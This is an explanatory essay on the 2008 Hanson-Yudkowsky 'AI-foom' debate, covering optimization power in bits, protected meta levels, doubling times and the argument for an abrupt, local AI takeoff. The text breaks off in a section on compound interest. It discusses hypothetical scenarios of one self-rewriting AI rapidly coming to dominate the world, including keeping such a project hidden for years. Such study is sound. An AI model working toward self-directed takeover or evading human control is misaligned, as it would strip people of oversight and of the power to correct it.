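# Earth's history as a succession of optimization processes, and the argument to an abrupt AI takeoff

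## The 2008 debate and the terms it used

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued, on a blog they both wrote for, about what would happen once machines could think as well as people. Both reasoned from the past. Yudkowsky described the history of life as a succession of optimization processes, which reliably find rare outcomes that rank high by some criterion. Natural selection came first, then human brains building on each other's work, and he expected the next to be an AI that rewrites its own program. He thought a single such AI could quickly go from insignificant to more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson described a history of economic growth in which a few great speedups separate long stretches of steady doubling. He expected another very large speedup, but he did not expect any one project to get far ahead of the others.

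Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. The debaters used "foom" for a takeoff that is both abrupt and confined to one project, and the exchange became known as the AI-foom debate.

### The order of events

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University. He had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, but on this subject he relied mostly on the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He credited his central idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had pointed out that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. Good called this an "intelligence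 explosion".

The argument began on the blog *Overcoming Bias* some months before the main exchange, when Hanson posted *Outside View of Singularity* on 20 June 2008. An outside view is a forecast based on the statistics of similar past cases rather than the details of the present one. Hanson counted perhaps four past transitions to faster growth (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) and projected that after the next one the economy would double every week to every month. He also argued that early adopters had gained less from each transition than from the one before, and that an AI in a basement was therefore unlikely to take over the world.

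Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", which he offered as a "down payment" on his views. Hanson replied the same day in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism". He complained that Yudkowsky was setting his own untested theory against well-tested social science.

During the autumn, Yudkowsky wrote posts explaining what he meant by optimization. The main exchange began on 12 November, when Hanson described an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its own tools to improve those tools in private until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. About fifty posts followed, including a few by guests Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson published "What Core Argument?" on 10 December, and Yudkowsky listed his positions the next day in "What I Think, If Not Why".

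Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again on 29 June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Yudkowsky defended the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. According to Hanson's report, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson called this a win but put little weight on it, since contrarians usually gain votes in such debates. Both men lost supporters, and the total fell by twenty, so the debate seems to have made more people unsure than it converted.

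In September 2013 MIRI published the posts as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). According to MIRI's notice, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!* (2013), the book also contains a transcript of the 2011 debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky on how a takeoff might unfold. The book can mislead readers because it places the June posts after the first batch from November, out of the order in which they were written, and retitles "Optimization and the Singularity" as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky had told the Jane Street audience that "singularity" had by then acquired several incompatible meanings. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* keeps the original title in its list of the posts.

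### Optimization and its measure

Yudkowsky's June post introduces optimization with the example of a car whose owner wants to travel. If the car's parts were rearranged at random, the result would almost certainly not be a vehicle of any kind, let alone one as useful to the owner. Relative to what the owner wants, the car is an extremely improbable arrangement of its parts. An optimization process is anything that can regularly produce arrangements that are improbable in this sense. Human designers qualify, and so does natural selection, although nobody does the selecting and the only criterion is success at leaving copies.

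Something can be optimized without being the best possible arrangement. Yudkowsky's September 2008 post *Optimization* illustrates this with a Toyota Corolla, which is made of roughly 10^29 atoms. A few arrangements of those atoms would make a faster, safer or more economical car, so the Corolla is not optimal. It is still optimized, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements make a working car, and its designers had to find one of them.

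He proposed to count this improbability in bits. Start with a ranking of the possible outcomes from worse to better, and a way of measuring how much of the whole space any group of outcomes takes up (if the outcomes are finite in number, counting them will do). Find the outcome that the process actually reached. Add up all the outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the size of the whole space. The result, p, is the chance that one random draw would do as well or better. Then

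bits of optimization = log₂(1/p).

Each additional bit halves the size of the target. A random draw would match a 20-bit result about once in a million tries, and a 40-bit result about once in 1.1 trillion (2^40) tries.

Yudkowsky discussed several of the measure's weak points in *Measuring Optimization Power*, posted in October 2008. The measure requires a ranking of outcomes by preference. Any exact sequence of thirty coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so it would count as thirty bits of optimization if some mind had wanted precisely that sequence. His answer was that an observer should credit a system with a goal only when doing so helps predict what the system will do next. For example, someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue could predict its victory far more easily than its moves.

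The measure also leaves out effort. A reader of the September post objected that, if time and the number of attempts don't count, the "best" method is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky dealt with this by defining intelligence separately, as optimization power relative to the resources used. He could therefore call evolution stupid while admitting that no engineer could yet build a butterfly.

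Yudkowsky also conceded that nobody can calculate the figure outside small formal problems, so no one has a table of bits per century to compare with Hanson's growth rates. He wrote in November that his view of optimization supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. He might say that things should speed up at some point, but not by how much.

### Object level and meta level

Yudkowsky's argument also depends on distinguishing what an optimization process produces, which he called the object level, from the structure of the process itself, which he called the meta level. In evolution, a cat is on the object level, and the far simpler cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it is on the meta level.

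When a human brain worked out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the brain was the meta level and the theorem was an object-level product. Although the theorem describes how to reason well, Yudkowsky remarked that the first person to invent it "did not become a Bayesian". The discoverer could not rewrite their own brain to follow the rule.

Occasionally, a product of an optimization process changes the process itself. After sexual reproduction evolved, selection worked on genes that each generation shuffled into new combinations. Yudkowsky counted writing and science as changes of this sort in human history, though shallow ones compared with the brain itself. He held that evolution and human thought have mostly run on a protected meta level, which their own products leave almost unchanged, and that a self-rewriting AI would not run on one.

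### Doubling time

Hanson instead tracked population and resource use, and he described growth by its doubling time, the time a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. At a growth rate of g per year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, so an economy growing by 4% a year doubles in about 18 years. An economy that doubled every month would grow by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, in a year. If it doubled every week, the fastest rate in Hanson's range for the next transition, it would grow by a factor of 2^52, or more than four quadrillion, in a year.

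Yudkowsky's scenario, as Hanson understood it, required far faster growth than even that. In December Hanson estimated that for an AI to go from unimportance to mastery of the world, its capacity would have to grow by "over twenty orders of magnitude", "or sixty doublings", within about a week. (Sixty doublings make eighteen orders of magnitude; twenty would take sixty-six.) At one doubling a month, sixty doublings would take five years. To fit them into a week, the AI's capacity would have to double every 2.8 hours.

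Yudkowsky did not accept the figures. He expected that it would take some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude (seven to twenty doublings) before mastering nanotechnology, and then grow further. The two men differed partly because Hanson was measuring something like economic product, while Yudkowsky was measuring the quality of a mind's search.

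### Fast, discontinuous and local

Participants in the debate often conflated three claims about growth: that it will be fast, that it will be discontinuous, and that it will be local. Growth is fast if its doubling time is short. It is discontinuous if it departs sharply from its earlier trend, whatever the speed before or after. It is local if it happens inside one project or system and the wider economy does not share in it.

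None of the three implies another. An economy that had always doubled every month would be growing very fast without any break in its trend. Farming broke with the trend of the hunting era, yet farming economies grew slowly by modern standards. One mind or company might come to dominate the world through slow accumulation. Hanson thought a single ruling mind was much more likely to arise eventually than suddenly.

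Hanson accepted that the change would be fast, as his range of a week to a month shows. He also accepted that there would be a break, but in the rate of growth. In a June 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, he wrote that he expected a "societal discontinuity more dramatic than those" of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, though he soon called the sentence a bit too bold and quoted a milder draft. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, where steady growth makes a straight line, Hanson's line bends sharply upward and continues. Yudkowsky expected something closer to a jump in the line itself, with the AI's abilities rising quickly to near the limit of its hardware.

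Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about locality. This was easy to miss because the usual descriptions of foom combined all three claims. In "AI Go Foom", Hanson tried to restate Yudkowsky's case by describing a single computer that went "in a few days" from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world. Evidence for one part of that description need not support the others. If AI made research ten times faster in every laboratory, growth would be fast, but no laboratory would have gained on its rivals. The Jane Street motion came closer to isolating the disagreement because it compared the shares of the world that first movers would hold.

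### The opening probabilities

Hanson put numbers on the disagreement on 18 November 2008, in his post "Setting the Stage". He began by saying that he and Yudkowsky agreed machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, either through hand-coding, in which people write the program from their own insights, or through emulation, in which they copy a particular human brain into software. Hanson thought emulation would probably come first, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-coding. Hanson wrote that they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning" change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put it below 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

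The guess was far too low. A reader commented that the gap didn't seem dramatic unless Yudkowsky's real figure was something like 70%, and Yudkowsky replied that it was above 70% for the next century. Hanson took this as the chance of a "friendliness-needing event" by 2108, one that would make it vital for the AI to have benevolent goals, and repeated his own figure of less than 1%.

The two men were estimating slightly different events. Hanson explained that his figure was the probability of a sudden jump given that somebody does hand-code such an AI. Yudkowsky's was the probability of a takeoff within the century, which allowed for the possibility that nobody builds the AI in that time. Correcting for this difference widens the gap between them. A takeoff requires an AI, so anyone who gives 70% to a takeoff within the century must give at least 70% to a takeoff given that the AI arrives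 in that time.

However, Yudkowsky's event was broader than Hanson's, since an AI can need benevolent goals even if it appears gradually or with warning. In December Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not require a week and that a foom lasting two years would still support it. Hanson observed that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". Some of his 70% may therefore have rested on takeoffs too slow or too visible to fall within Hanson's 1%, though neither of them worked out how much.

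## Yudkowsky's history of optimization, from the first replicator to science

Before arguing with Hanson about the future, Yudkowsky wanted to know whether they disagreed about the past. On 19 November 2008, the day after Hanson posted his opening probabilities, Yudkowsky published "The First World Takeover", a short history of the universe up to the origin of life. MIRI later reprinted it in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. Over the next five days he continued the history through cells and brains to writing. His June post "Optimization and the Singularity" had already sketched the whole history.

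### Before life

On this account, the universe contained no optimization for about its first nine billion years. How common an object was depended only on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Stars were common because they burn for a long time. But a star that burned unusually long or bright did not pass on its characteristics, so later stars were no more likely to resemble it.

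Measuring optimization in bits shows how little random draws can achieve. Finding something with 1,000 bits of optimization by random sampling would take about 2^1,000 samples, or about 10^301, while the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Yudkowsky therefore expected no lifeless universe to contain anything of that complexity. He guessed that studying the cells of one butterfly would keep a castaway better entertained than studying all the stars beyond Earth. The early universe had plenty of hydrogen but no search process that built on its own earlier results.

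Yudkowsky allowed that the draws did not all come from quite the same distribution, because stars made planets more likely, and planets made it more likely that amino acids would form in a pool somewhere. But amino acids did not produce more planets, and no step was repeated with improvements.

### The first replicator

The chain became a loop when some pattern began to cause copies of itself. Yudkowsky did not specify which pattern. It may have been a short strand of RNA, a molecule that can both store information and drive chemical reactions, or a catalytic hypercycle, a loop of chemicals in which each makes the next more likely to form.

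He illustrated the effect with made-up figures. Suppose the first replicator had a 10^-30 chance of forming, and then made ten billion (10^10) copies of itself. An observer who picked things at random from all the planets with tidal pools would now come across the pattern with probability

10^-30 × 10^10 = 10^-20.

Copying had made the pattern ten billion times more common, but copying alone only multiplies what already exists. If every copy had been perfect, the pool would have filled with one kind of molecule and nothing further would have happened.

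Yudkowsky thought the imperfect copies mattered far more. Each error produced a slightly different pattern, and a few of these replicated better than the original. They became more common, and errors in copying them produced similar patterns, so each improvement became a new starting point for the search.

Keeping partial improvements can greatly reduce the number of trials a search needs. Suppose a pattern has 100 features, each either right or wrong, and works only if all of them are right. A random draw will succeed about once in 2^100 (roughly 10^30) tries. Now suppose that each correct feature helps the pattern replicate a little, even while others are wrong. A search that keeps every improvement can settle the features one at a time, in at most 100 trials. Natural selection is far less efficient than that, and it can follow such a path only where the intermediate forms also replicate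 well.

Yudkowsky argued from this that the quantity of living matter is the wrong thing to measure. Any mountain on the early Earth outweighed all the copies of the first replicator. Evolution uses up material because the number of copies is its only record of which patterns do better. A device that could measure how well each pattern would replicate and then search near the best ones would find the same designs with almost no material.

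Yudkowsky also imagined replacing several tons of the earliest replicators with a few dozen modern cells, or with a roundworm and its 302 neurons. The mass of life would collapse, but its designs would be billions of years more advanced, and the lost mass would return within a handful of doublings. By Hanson's measures, population and resource use, the swap would at first look like a disaster.

Yudkowsky called the first replicator's emergence a takeover because nothing else in the universe was searching, and every living thing descends from that replicator. Strictly, he said, evolution took over, since few copies of the original molecule remain. He also thought that no extrapolation could have predicted this break. An observer who had seen only stars and rocks would have found the idea of a squirrel absurd. Yudkowsky did not claim that he would have done better, and he wondered whether he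 would have expected the replicator to stop at the walls of its tidal pool.

Hanson replied that he had no important disagreement with this. He thought life had probably begun before the Earth formed, so the empty period might have been much shorter than nine billion years, but he said this hardly mattered. Agreeing did little to weaken his own position, since a world with one replicator and no rivals does not much resemble an industry full of competing projects.

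### Brains, language and writing

For most of the history of life, brains were products of the search and contributed little to it. A cat learns throughout its life, but what it has learned disappears when it dies. Yudkowsky called this a lack of cumulative optimization power. Animal brains also lacked generality. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but evolution produced both designs, and neither animal can work out how to build what the other builds.

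Humans overcame both limits. They began to make many kinds of things, too quickly for natural selection to have shaped the designs significantly. Language, and later writing, let people pass on their skills, so each generation could start from what the last one knew and make more complicated things. Yudkowsky estimated that natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. The difference did not surprise him, because natural selection began by accident, whereas brains are the product of a very long period of optimization.

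Yudkowsky attributed the speed to abstraction. Natural selection tests a mutation through the lives and deaths of many organisms that carry it. A brain can examine a few possibilities, work out what generally makes them good or bad, and predict how others will turn out, so it doesn't have to try most of them. "Surprised by Brains" makes this point in an imaginary dialogue between two observers who have watched evolution but never seen an intelligent being. When one predicts that brains will leap straight to good designs, the other asks whether they will do it by clairvoyance or precognition.

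Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) uses "insight" to mean knowledge, such as Newton's calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. It contrasts this with a parable about creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to things, and later a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that general addition would bring them no further advantage, so it never evolves.

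Evolution has occasionally produced something close to an insight. Yudkowsky's example was the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. When it first evolved, it could produce many more kinds of protein than cells were using, which made a great many later adaptations easier. He thought the same might be true of the learning rules built into neurons. Such cases are rare in evolution, but people look for general principles on purpose and, when they find a good idea, examine the ideas near it.

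### The protected meta level

Despite these differences, Yudkowsky thought that evolution and human thought both run on a protected meta level, which he compared to an interpreter in programming. An interpreter runs other programs, which can do very complicated things without altering it. Natural selection, he suggested, is protected in the same way. Each new adaptation makes others possible, so a gene pool builds on its own complexity, but the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection continues much as before. The brain has the same role in human history. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but scientists have the same prefrontal cortex, temporal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers, and nobody has begun to redesign them.

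Science as a method reaches the meta level, since it teaches people how to think, but Yudkowsky gave two reasons for thinking that its effect there is limited. The best available training in reasoning cannot turn an arbitrary person into Albert Einstein, although by Yudkowsky's account only a few minor genetic quirks separate the two brains. And telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment will accomplish little. The comparison with Einstein is weak because it assumes without evidence that genes explain most of the difference. The comparison with chimpanzees is stronger because it shows that the rule is useful only to a brain that can already do most of the reasoning.

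Earth's history then looks like a series of optimizers working at a roughly constant rate while their products improve at an accelerating rate. Yudkowsky compared this to someone jumping between islands in a sea where good islands tend to lie near better ones. The jumper keeps reaching better islands without getting better at jumping. Once in a long while, a product such as sex or science slightly changes the optimizer itself, as if the jumper's legs had changed, and progress is faster from then on.

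Readers questioned both halves of this picture. One argued that natural selection is not simple, because the ecosystem determines which creatures survive, and an ecosystem is more complicated than any creature in it. Yudkowsky's distinction holds if the meta level includes only the search procedure and the ecosystem counts as the problem to be solved. But organisms make up most of an ecosystem, so evolution's products constantly change the problem.

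Another reader pointed out that brains change as they learn. In blind people who read Braille, for instance, the visual cortex takes on a new function. Yudkowsky replied that by a constant brain he meant constant learning algorithms, including those by which the brain rewires itself. The reader answered that nobody knew whether the brain has such fixed algorithms. Yudkowsky was assuming that it does, and he had not shown this to be true.

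### Why meta-level changes are rare

Yudkowsky's *Life's Story Continues* (2008) attributes this rarity to evolution's lack of foresight. A mutation that would speed up evolution over the next thousand generations will die out unless it also helps its carriers within the next two or so. The long-term benefits of sex therefore cannot explain why sex first spread.

A reader objected that immediate and long-term benefits often coincide. Parasites adapt to their hosts, so parents benefit immediately when their offspring differ from them, and that variety also speeds up evolution in the long run. Yudkowsky had told another reader that he found the parasite explanation plausible. He had meant only that the origin of sex was not a straightforward problem.

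He thought human societies neglect meta-level improvements for similar reasons. The benefits are late and uncertain, and mostly go to people other than the investor. His example was prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. He and Hanson both thought these were promising, but almost nobody was funding them.

If this is right, meta-level changes are not necessarily weak or hard to devise just because the record contains few of them. But that also leaves very few cases for judging how strong they are.

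### Which innovations changed the process

In June Yudkowsky named cells, DNA and sex as the times when genes changed natural selection itself. Hanson replied with a list of the main events in the fossil record and asked how they fitted. Yudkowsky went through these events one by one in November, and his answers were less clear-cut than his June list.

| Innovation | What it changed | Yudkowsky's classification |
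|---|---|---|
| Cells | Genes and chemicals inside one boundary reproduce or fail together | Borderline |
| DNA | Separates stored information from the molecules that do the work, and preserves it more accurately | Meta level, at least in part |
| Bacteria that grow in threads; single cells with a nucleus | New forms of life | Of no special importance |
| Sex | Adds mating and recombination to the cycle of mutation and selection | Meta level, and the clearest case |
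| Multicellular animals | Cells with identical genes take on different jobs | Object level, but with huge effects |
| Writing | Lets knowledge outlast the people who found it | Meta level, but shallow |
| Science | Teaches people how to test ideas | Meta level, but shallow |

Yudkowsky considered cells a borderline case of meta-level change because they did not quite change the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. He thought their main effect was to make cooperation advantageous. A useful chemical drifting in open water benefits everything nearby, but inside a cell it benefits only the genes that share the cell. This made specialization possible and opened up a vast range of new designs. He called the classification a matter of taste, but thought that anyone who counts sex as a meta-level change should count cells too.

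A reader asked Yudkowsky how he knew that the point of a cell boundary was its influence on later evolution. The reader noted that a boundary also speeds up reactions by keeping chemicals from drifting apart, which would be an ordinary object-level advantage. Yudkowsky agreed that this was probably the immediate benefit. The influence on later evolution was an unplanned side effect.

Yudkowsky also had trouble classifying DNA. When RNA stores information and does the chemical work, a molecule's shape has to suit both its chemical job and copying. Once DNA took over storing information, other molecules could take whatever shape worked best. He wondered whether any change that opens up so many new designs should count as meta-level, and joked that his abstractions were "already breaking down". DNA also affected the optimization process more directly by preserving information more accurately,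 which lets a genome hold more information before errors destroy as much as selection adds.

Yudkowsky dismissed cells with a nucleus in a few words, perhaps too quickly. A later reader, citing the biologists Nick Lane and William Martin, pointed out that these cells contain mitochondria, which supply enough energy to support a much larger genome. That would have widened evolution's search considerably and made complex multicellular life possible.

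Sex is the clearest case because it added steps to the cycle. In an asexual population, two useful mutations that arise in different individuals can come together only if a descendant of one individual develops the other's mutation. Sex can combine them within a few generations. Yudkowsky expected it to make new adaptations replace old ones faster and to raise the limit on how much genetic information a species can maintain.

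Some readers wanted to add sexual selection to the list, since an animal that chooses a clever mate is using its brain to shape the brains of the next generation. Yudkowsky rejected this, arguing that mate choice puts extra pressure on certain traits but does not give evolution foresight. Early humans did not choose mates for a mutation in the visual cortex that was useless in itself but would make useful mutations possible later.

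In Yudkowsky's classification, an innovation could be important without being meta-level. Multicellular animals, for example, had enormous effects without changing how evolution works. He also thought that little happened on the meta level between the first sexual animals and the arrival of humans, although brains became far more sophisticated in that time. Hanson agreed that an innovation's impact depends on much more than whether it is meta-level, and accepted that meta-level innovations might be bigger on average.

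### Optimization velocity

To explain why some periods saw faster progress than others, Yudkowsky used the term "optimization velocity" for how quickly a process finds improvements. In evolution, he would measure it by how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. Population size can be a misleading guide. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. It may displace the older kind, but if the supply of rabbits stays the same, the land will support fewer wolves.

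He divided velocity into three components:

- The slope of the search neighbourhood is how many better designs lie close to the present one, how much better they are and how easy they are to reach.
- Resources are what the search has to work with, such as the number of individuals in a population or the computing power available to a program.
- Efficiency is how much searching the process gets out of a given amount of resources, which depends on how the process works.

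Meta-level changes affect efficiency. Sex, for example, lets a population of the same size find and combine good mutations faster. An object-level change can still raise velocity through the other two components. If an adaptation helps a species get more food, the population grows, and a larger population produces more mutations in each generation.

Extra resources may not help very much, however. Yudkowsky guessed that velocity would rise only with the logarithm of population size, up to the point where the population is already trying every nearby mutation. He assumed that the benefits of useful mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare. He said he was estimating by eye, but a standard result supports him if each round of selection keeps only the best mutation. When N useful mutations have an average benefit of m, the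 expected benefit of the best one is

m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N), or roughly m × (ln N + 0.58).

The best of a thousand useful mutations should be worth about 7.5 times the average, and the best of a million about 14.4 times. A thousandfold increase in the number of mutations therefore does not quite double the gain.

This formula gives the gain in a single round. If the population stays the same size and each improvement leads to a neighbourhood just as promising as the last, every round adds about the same amount, so total progress grows linearly. It levels off only when the genome holds as much information as selection can protect from mutation.

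Progress can also accelerate without any change on the meta level. Yudkowsky pointed out that a species with more genes, or a society with more knowledge, has more things it can improve. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the amount A already accumulated, then

dA/dt = kA, which gives A(t) = A(0) × e^(kt).

This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of ln 2 / k. Both k and the way the search works stay the same. The search speeds up only because it has reached a richer neighbourhood, so acceleration in the historical record is not by itself evidence that the optimizer changed.

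Sudden jumps aren't necessarily evidence of that either. One innovation may happen to put another within reach, which leads to a third, and so on. Yudkowsky called this a cascade and compared it to falling up the stairs. From far enough away, a cascade looks like a break in the trend even though the pressure behind it has been steady.

This flexibility is also a weakness, because nobody has measured the slope, resources and efficiency of past searches separately. A historian can therefore explain almost any speedup after the fact by choosing a suitable combination. Yudkowsky admitted that his theory had many parameters, and said he might have to give it up if Hanson could explain the data with a simpler causal model. To address this, Yudkowsky (2013) later proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side write down curves for the return on investment in better thinking,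 to show which assumptions the historical record would falsify.

### Culture as the work of unchanged brains

Yudkowsky's history contains two major optimizers up to the present, natural selection and the human brain. A common retelling adds culture or the economy as a separate stage between brains and AI, but in Yudkowsky's scheme culture is what brains have accumulated by building on each other's work. People do the searching, and a library stores the results, much as a genome stores the results of natural selection.

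Hanson may have encouraged the retelling in June, when he described the top level of Yudkowsky's scheme as a choice between "natural selection, flesh brains with culture, or full AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky replied that he felt a little overinterpreted, but he did not object to this phrase. The phrase is a fair summary as long as brains and culture are treated as a unit, since brains did not become major optimizers until they could share what they learned.

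Yudkowsky described the layers in December. Natural selection designed the brain. People used their brains to develop the idea of science, used science to learn about gravity, and used what they learned to design bridges. Science is an important layer, but it depends on the brain and does not replace it.

The economy similarly affects optimization velocity. Farming supported many more brains, and its surpluses let some people specialize, which increased the resources available for thought. Writing and science improved efficiency, and each discovery made others possible. None of this required a new kind of searcher. Yudkowsky also doubted that recent human evolution had made much difference. The economic historian Gregory Clark had argued that some populations evolved more industrious habits between 1200 and 1800. Yudkowsky wrote that even if this were true, it would amount to adjusting a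 few small settings.

In the same December post, Yudkowsky argued that people overlook the brain's contribution because they cannot observe it. They can see that one person knows more than another or uses a better method, so they credit knowledge and method. Introspection does not reveal the algorithms that make both possible, and all healthy humans have much the same ones. He said one basically has to look at a chimpanzee to see what happens when the algorithms differ.

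A reader objected that looking only at neurons misses most of the change, and suggested treating people, their tools and their culture as a single system. Such a system has been improving itself throughout history, and its meta level, the part that does the improving, has never had much protection from change. The objection has some force because it is hard to say how much of human achievement to credit to the brain. A programmer who designs a complex machine in an afternoon relies on programming languages, computers and centuries of mathematics, and someone with the same brain born fifty thousand years ago would not have designed such a machine.

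## The argument from that history to an abrupt AI takeoff

Yudkowsky's history of optimization ends with brains that have stayed much the same while their products improved. To get from there to an abrupt AI takeoff, he had to argue that the next step would be unlike the earlier ones. He made the case in pieces, first in his June 2008 post and then in a series of posts between 23 November and 5 December. It has four premises:

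1. Changes in the structure of optimization have broken long-standing trends before.
2. Nearly all progress so far has run on a protected meta level.
3. An AI that rewrites its own algorithms removes that protection.
4. When an optimizer's output feeds back into the optimizer, the result is either stagnation or an explosion.

If all four are true, a self-rewriting AI will achieve little on its own until its programmers have made it good enough, and then it will improve abruptly. The first three alone support only the weaker conclusion that past growth rates are a poor guide to how fast such an AI will improve. None of the four is about whether the gains would stay inside one project. Yudkowsky argued on other grounds that they would.

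### Two precedents for a break

Yudkowsky's main precedents were the first replicator and the human brain. The two observers in his dialogue *Surprised by Brains* know only about the replicator. One of them, Believer, has noticed that some hominids have begun to talk, and predicts that they will soon design complicated machines much faster than evolution could. The other, Skeptic, supposes this means about 50% faster, but Believer means a thousand times faster.

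Skeptic's objections are sensible for someone who has seen only evolution. Skeptic argues that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, that finding complex designs has always taken millions of years, and that there must be diminishing returns to better brains. Skeptic also objects that brains have no ribosomes, so even very clever ones cannot build anything. Believer can only reply that the brains will think of a way, and Skeptic complains that Believer is treating them as "magic fairy dust".

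People raise similar objections to an abrupt AI takeoff, for instance that a program without hands could do little in the physical world. Believer argues badly but turns out to be right, and even too cautious. Believer's boldest forecast is that after another billion years of evolution, brains will be able to design a thousand-part machine in as little as ten years.

A reader asked how this was more than a surface analogy. Yudkowsky answered that it wasn't: "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He said the main point was to avoid absurdity bias, the tendency to think something improbable because it sounds ridiculous. Someone with this bias would have dismissed the replicator and the brain, and might dismiss a self-improving AI for equally poor reasons.

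Another reader objected that the dialogue shows that radical change is possible, not that it is probable. This seems right, because Yudkowsky chose two cases that he already knew had been breaks, and he acknowledged picking his analogies with "knowledge not itself contained in the analogy". A fair estimate of the probability would also have to count the structural changes that made little difference and the Believers who were wrong. The timing also favours Believer, who speaks just as humans are starting to talk. A hundred million years earlier, the same forecast would have been just as correct about brains but useless for predicting when the change would come.

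### Five levels of optimization

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a 1 December post reprinted in his book with Hanson, Yudkowsky replaced the simple division between meta level and object level with five levels. He called the boundaries semi-arbitrary. The order of the levels matters more, because a change at one level affects everything below it.

| Level | What it contains | Its course in human history |
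|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the brain | Natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate |
| Cognitive | The brain's algorithms, which people cannot observe in themselves | Improved over hundreds of millions of years, then roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to find things out, such as science | Growing, with occasional large advances |
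| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Growing, with each discovery helping to produce others |
| Object | Particular problems and their solutions, such as a bridge | Growing, as people reinvest what they produce |

The protection covers the top two levels. Yudkowsky saw a rough pattern in this history. While natural selection worked at a constant rate, brains improved linearly or with slight acceleration. Once brains were roughly constant, knowledge and technology grew exponentially or somewhat faster. He reasoned that if a constant optimizer can produce exponential growth, an optimizer that improves along with its products should do something quite different.

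Soon after publishing this pattern, he questioned part of it in a postscript. He wrote that economic output clearly grows exponentially, because people reinvest it, but that the growth of knowledge is harder to judge. He was not sure that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history, as a steady doubling might imply. Without an agreed unit of knowledge, the claim that brains and ideas have followed different curves is only an impression.

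### How a self-rewriting AI removes the protection

Yudkowsky explained the change with two programming tasks. In the first, a programmer writes a chess program by applying knowledge of chess and metaknowledge about programming, using a brain that natural selection designed. A sufficiently advanced AI could write the program in much the same way, though its designers would take the place of natural selection. Writing the program would not change the AI.

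Now suppose the task is to find a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. The AI can treat this as an ordinary object-level problem. But if its own memory uses X, it can install the new algorithm in itself. This improves all its later work, including its next attempt to redesign itself. In Yudkowsky's terms, the metacognitive level and the object level have become the same.

Some things would remain fixed, such as the laws of physics and, at first, the computer's machine code. Yudkowsky did not think they mattered here, because they do not determine how the AI searches for improvements.

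He also allowed that an invention might remove only a little of the protection. In June he gave the example of a series of drugs that each added 5 IQ points. He could well believe that the economy would then double about every seven years, because the basic structure of optimization would be much the same. So in his argument, whether an invention causes a takeoff depends on how deeply it changes the optimizer.

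AI companies now use AI to develop its successors, though not quite as Yudkowsky pictured it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times.

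Code that trains an AI belongs to Yudkowsky's metacognitive level, because it builds the system that does the thinking. But people at Anthropic still decided which problems mattered and which results to trust, and the company wrote that no AI could yet design and develop its own successor without them. Yudkowsky had described a program rewriting itself directly in memory, whereas Anthropic's improvements pass through human decisions and the training of new models. The metacognitive level's protection is therefore weakening gradually.

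### The bond and the equations

To show what happens when output feeds back into the process that produced it, Yudkowsky used a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows by the same amount every year: $10, $20, $30. With y for the total, t for time and m for the yearly payment,

y = f(t) = m × t.

If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, those bonds pay interest too. The rate of growth now depends on how much the owner has accumulated:

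dy/dt = f(y) = m × y, which gives y = y(0) × e^(mt).

The difference is small at first and then becomes very large. Suppose the bond cost $200 and pays 5% a year. After 30 years, an owner who kept the interest in a drawer would have $500 in all, and one who reinvested it every year would have $864. After 100 years, the first owner would have $1,200 and the second about $26,300.

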